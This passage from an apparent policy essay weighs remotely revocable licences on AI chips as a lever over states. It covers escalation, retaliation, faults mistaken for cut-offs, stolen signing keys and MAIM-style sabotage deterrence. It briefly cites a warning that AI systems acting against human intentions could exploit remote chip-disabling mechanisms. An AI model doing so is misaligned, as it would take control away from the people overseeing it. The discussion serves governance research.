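Using the power once would weaken it, because other buyers would then look for chips without locks. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman calls the ability to track and disable chips an "enormous transfer of power" to the United States and compares it with European fears about the F-35, an American fighter jet. The jet has no kill switch, but a former American defence official told *Wired* that its maintenance, software updates and intelligence all depend on the United States.

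Buyers may decide to depend less on licensed chips long before they can replace them. The European Union wants to make 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers, but Kellerman cites an estimate that it will reach only 11.7 per cent. Suppose licensed chips supply 60 per cent of a state's computing when the authority cuts off another state. If the first state then replaces a quarter of its remaining licensed chips each year with equivalent unlocked ones, licensed chips will supply only 25 per cent of its computing after three years. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, the state could then recover from losing them in three months instead of ten.

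An authority that never used the power would avoid this, but then perhaps nobody would believe its threats. Drezner also found, somewhat encouragingly, that sanctions threats often succeed before anyone imposes the sanctions.

### Acting before the chips stop

A state that expects its chips to be switched off may bring forward whatever it planned to do with them, such as finishing a training run or launching a cyberattack. This pressure is stronger with flexHEG's calendar deadlines than with licences that count clock cycles, because the state can save unused cycles for later. With Petrie's nonce-based blocks, the state might also interpret an attack on its electricity grid as an attempt to stop its AI, since a power cut erases the chips' remaining allowance.

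The state might also use force early. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended American oil sales to it. Japan had perhaps two years' supply, and its leaders decided to seize oilfields in South-East Asia before it ran out. They attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The embargo was only one cause of the attack, as Japan was already at war in China, but the case shows that a limited reserve can lead a state to go to war before the reserve runs out, even though it also allows time for talks.

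Writers on AI describe similar incentives, though without such a precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to become a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a country's adversaries might risk nuclear escalation to stop it from gaining AI that threatened their sovereignty. Both papers are about a rival pulling ahead, but a mass shutdown could have the same effect. In the earlier example, a state with a quarter of its rival's computing power fell to a tenth after losing 60 per cent of its own.

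### Retaliation

When the United States tightened its chip export controls on 2 December 2024, China retaliated the next day by banning exports of the minerals gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in semiconductors and optical equipment. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. An authority that stopped chips already in Chinese data centres should expect at least as strong a response.

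Cyberattacks would be harder to contain. A state might attack the authority's licensing service, its data centres or its power companies. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. That warning might deter the state, but it also means a dispute over licences could lead to nuclear threats in a few steps.

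In 2007 the political scientists David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher found that a militarised dispute between two countries was up to six times as likely after one had imposed sanctions on the other. Governments tend to impose sanctions when relations are already bad, which probably explains part of the increase. Still, the result does not support the idea that economic pressure reliably replaces force.

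### Faults and outsiders

If its chips stopped during a crisis, a state could mistake a fault for a deliberate cut-off. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each week of a fault that stops the chips, and in calm times the state puts the weekly chance of a deliberate cut-off at 0.1 per cent. If the chips stopped, it would consider a fault ten times as likely as a cut-off. In a crisis it might put the weekly chance of a cut-off at 20 per cent, and would then be about 95 per cent sure that a stoppage caused by a fault was deliberate.

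These numbers are illustrative, but this kind of uncertainty is realistic. Ukraine still doesn't know for certain who limited the speed of its Starshield terminals, even though the United States is its partner and the two governments stayed in contact throughout. A hostile state would have less information and less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

A third party could also cause the shutdown. Someone who destroyed every copy of the authority's signing key would eventually stop the chips of the authority's friends as well as the state's. Someone who stole a flexHEG key might sign a licence requiring a firmware version that didn't exist, and any chip that accepted it would halt. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, or even AI systems acting against human intentions, could exploit a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. They think such mechanisms may be justified only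 where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

### Eight days or ninety

The length and number of licences determine how long the two sides can talk before any chip stops. Daily licences with seven in reserve leave at most 8 days, and 30-day licences with two in reserve leave at most 90. If the state's engineers needed two years to break the lock, they would have about 1 per cent of that time in 8 days and about 12 per cent in 90.

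Eight days might be enough for two governments that already trust each other. The American pause in sharing intelligence with Ukraine lasted about a week. But Washington and Moscow took 13 days to settle the Cuban missile crisis after President Kennedy learned of the missiles, and they had no dedicated hotline until the following year. Officials facing an eight-day limit would have to confirm the refusal, consult their allies and answer the demand while their engineers prepared for a shutdown. They would also be under pressure to retaliate while their chips still worked.

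With a 90-day delay, the authority can withdraw its refusal long before it harms anyone, which it could not do with a missile. But the state could finish a training run the size of Meta's Llama run in that time. A long delay therefore suits a policy dispute much better than an emergency over one dangerous model.

An authority could instead keep the reserve at eight days, promise 82 days' notice of any refusal, and sign daily licences as usual during the notice period. The state would normally have the same 90 days. The authority could cut the notice short in an emergency, but for that reason the promise would reassure the state less than licences it already held.

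### Compared with threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter each other from racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage any rival project that makes a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

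Critics doubt both conditions. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from saved progress, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those within its reach. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a moment of danger that would be hard to recognise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that nations would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably.

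Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful and that small acts of sabotage would show a rival how alarmed other states were. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Their point about ambiguity is reasonable, but a state can judge an attack on a power grid, which everyone can see, more easily than progress inside a foreign laboratory.

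If the locks held, the authority could use revocation to stop every licensed chip in a state without finding or entering any data centres. It would still need to know when to act. MIRI recommends earlier and more visible red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Licences could enforce a limit on cluster size without anyone having to judge how capable a model was.

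### Instead of bombing, or before it?

The best case for revocation as a substitute for attack is that a government may hack or bomb a foreign data centre if it believes a training run there threatens its survival and it has no other option. Refusing to license the chips would kill nobody directly, leave them intact and allow time for talks. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, includes chips that need periodic authorisation as a way to keep AI chips from spreading to dangerous users.

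The argument that revocation could lead to an attack is just as serious. By refusing licences, the authority would be declaring the project intolerable. If two-thirds of the state's computing kept running, as might happen in China, the authority would have to accept a public failure or do something stronger. The refusal would also warn the state, which might then hide its remaining chips or move them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its project and rejects talks would be confirming its belligerent intentions. An ordinary precaution could therefore be used to justify an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that once a project could withstand covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

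Neither case has direct evidence. A refusal seems more likely to substitute for further measures where licensed chips provide nearly all the computing power, as in the hypothetical Gulf state, because it could end the project by itself. Against a state with many chips of its own, a refusal is more likely to be a first step.

### Making a cut-off less dangerous

The authority could tighten limits in steps, refusing licences for a quarter of the chips in the first month and half in the second, or using flexHEG to reduce the largest cluster the state can run. Each step would show that the authority was serious while leaving the state some computing capacity to protect. But Hufbauer and colleagues, who study sanctions, warn that gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt. The authority may therefore have to accept a weaker threat to keep the crisis calmer.

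Advance notice that names the breach, the deadline and the remedy would make a fault harder to mistake for a revocation. The authority could also sign a daily list of any refusals. A chip that stopped without appearing on the list would probably have suffered a fault. But the state would have to believe the list, and advance notice always gives it time to use the chips before they stop.

An authority that shut chips down by withholding licences could offer to renew them in return for compliance, which it could not do if it had burnt out the circuits. To make the offer more believable, it could deposit signed licences with a neutral government, which would release them once inspectors confirmed that the breach had ended. These licences would also serve as a reserve if somebody destroyed the signing key. These arguments rest on reasoning rather than direct evidence, although Drezner's finding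 about rivals suggests that the state's doubts about what would happen after it complied are a real obstacle.

Exempting the chips that hospitals and power companies rely on would remove one cause of panic and retaliation. The cluster-size limit suggested earlier could provide this exemption, if flexHEG can enforce such a limit on a hostile state's premises.

Sastry and colleagues compare shared control of chips with permissive action links, the locks that prevent any one person from arming an American nuclear weapon. If several governments had to sign off before the chips stopped, the target would find it harder to blame a single country. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear locks prevent a dangerous act, while a chip signer who does nothing helps to cause the shutdown. To vote sensibly, signers would also need information about the state's training runs, which the state might regard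 as secret. Al Ramiah and colleagues would place the power to halt training within an international system with agreed rules and inspections, which would give the signers a common standard.

Some RAND researchers would rather make states less vulnerable than refine the threats between them. Mazarr proposes formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, together with enough resilience that neither side need fear a sudden attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience as a way to deter conflict. For licensed chips, this would mean letting a state keep enough unlocked ones to run its essential services. A government with something like the 5,000 older chips in the Gulf example would have less reason to panic when its licences ran out, and the authority could still stop its largest training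 runs.
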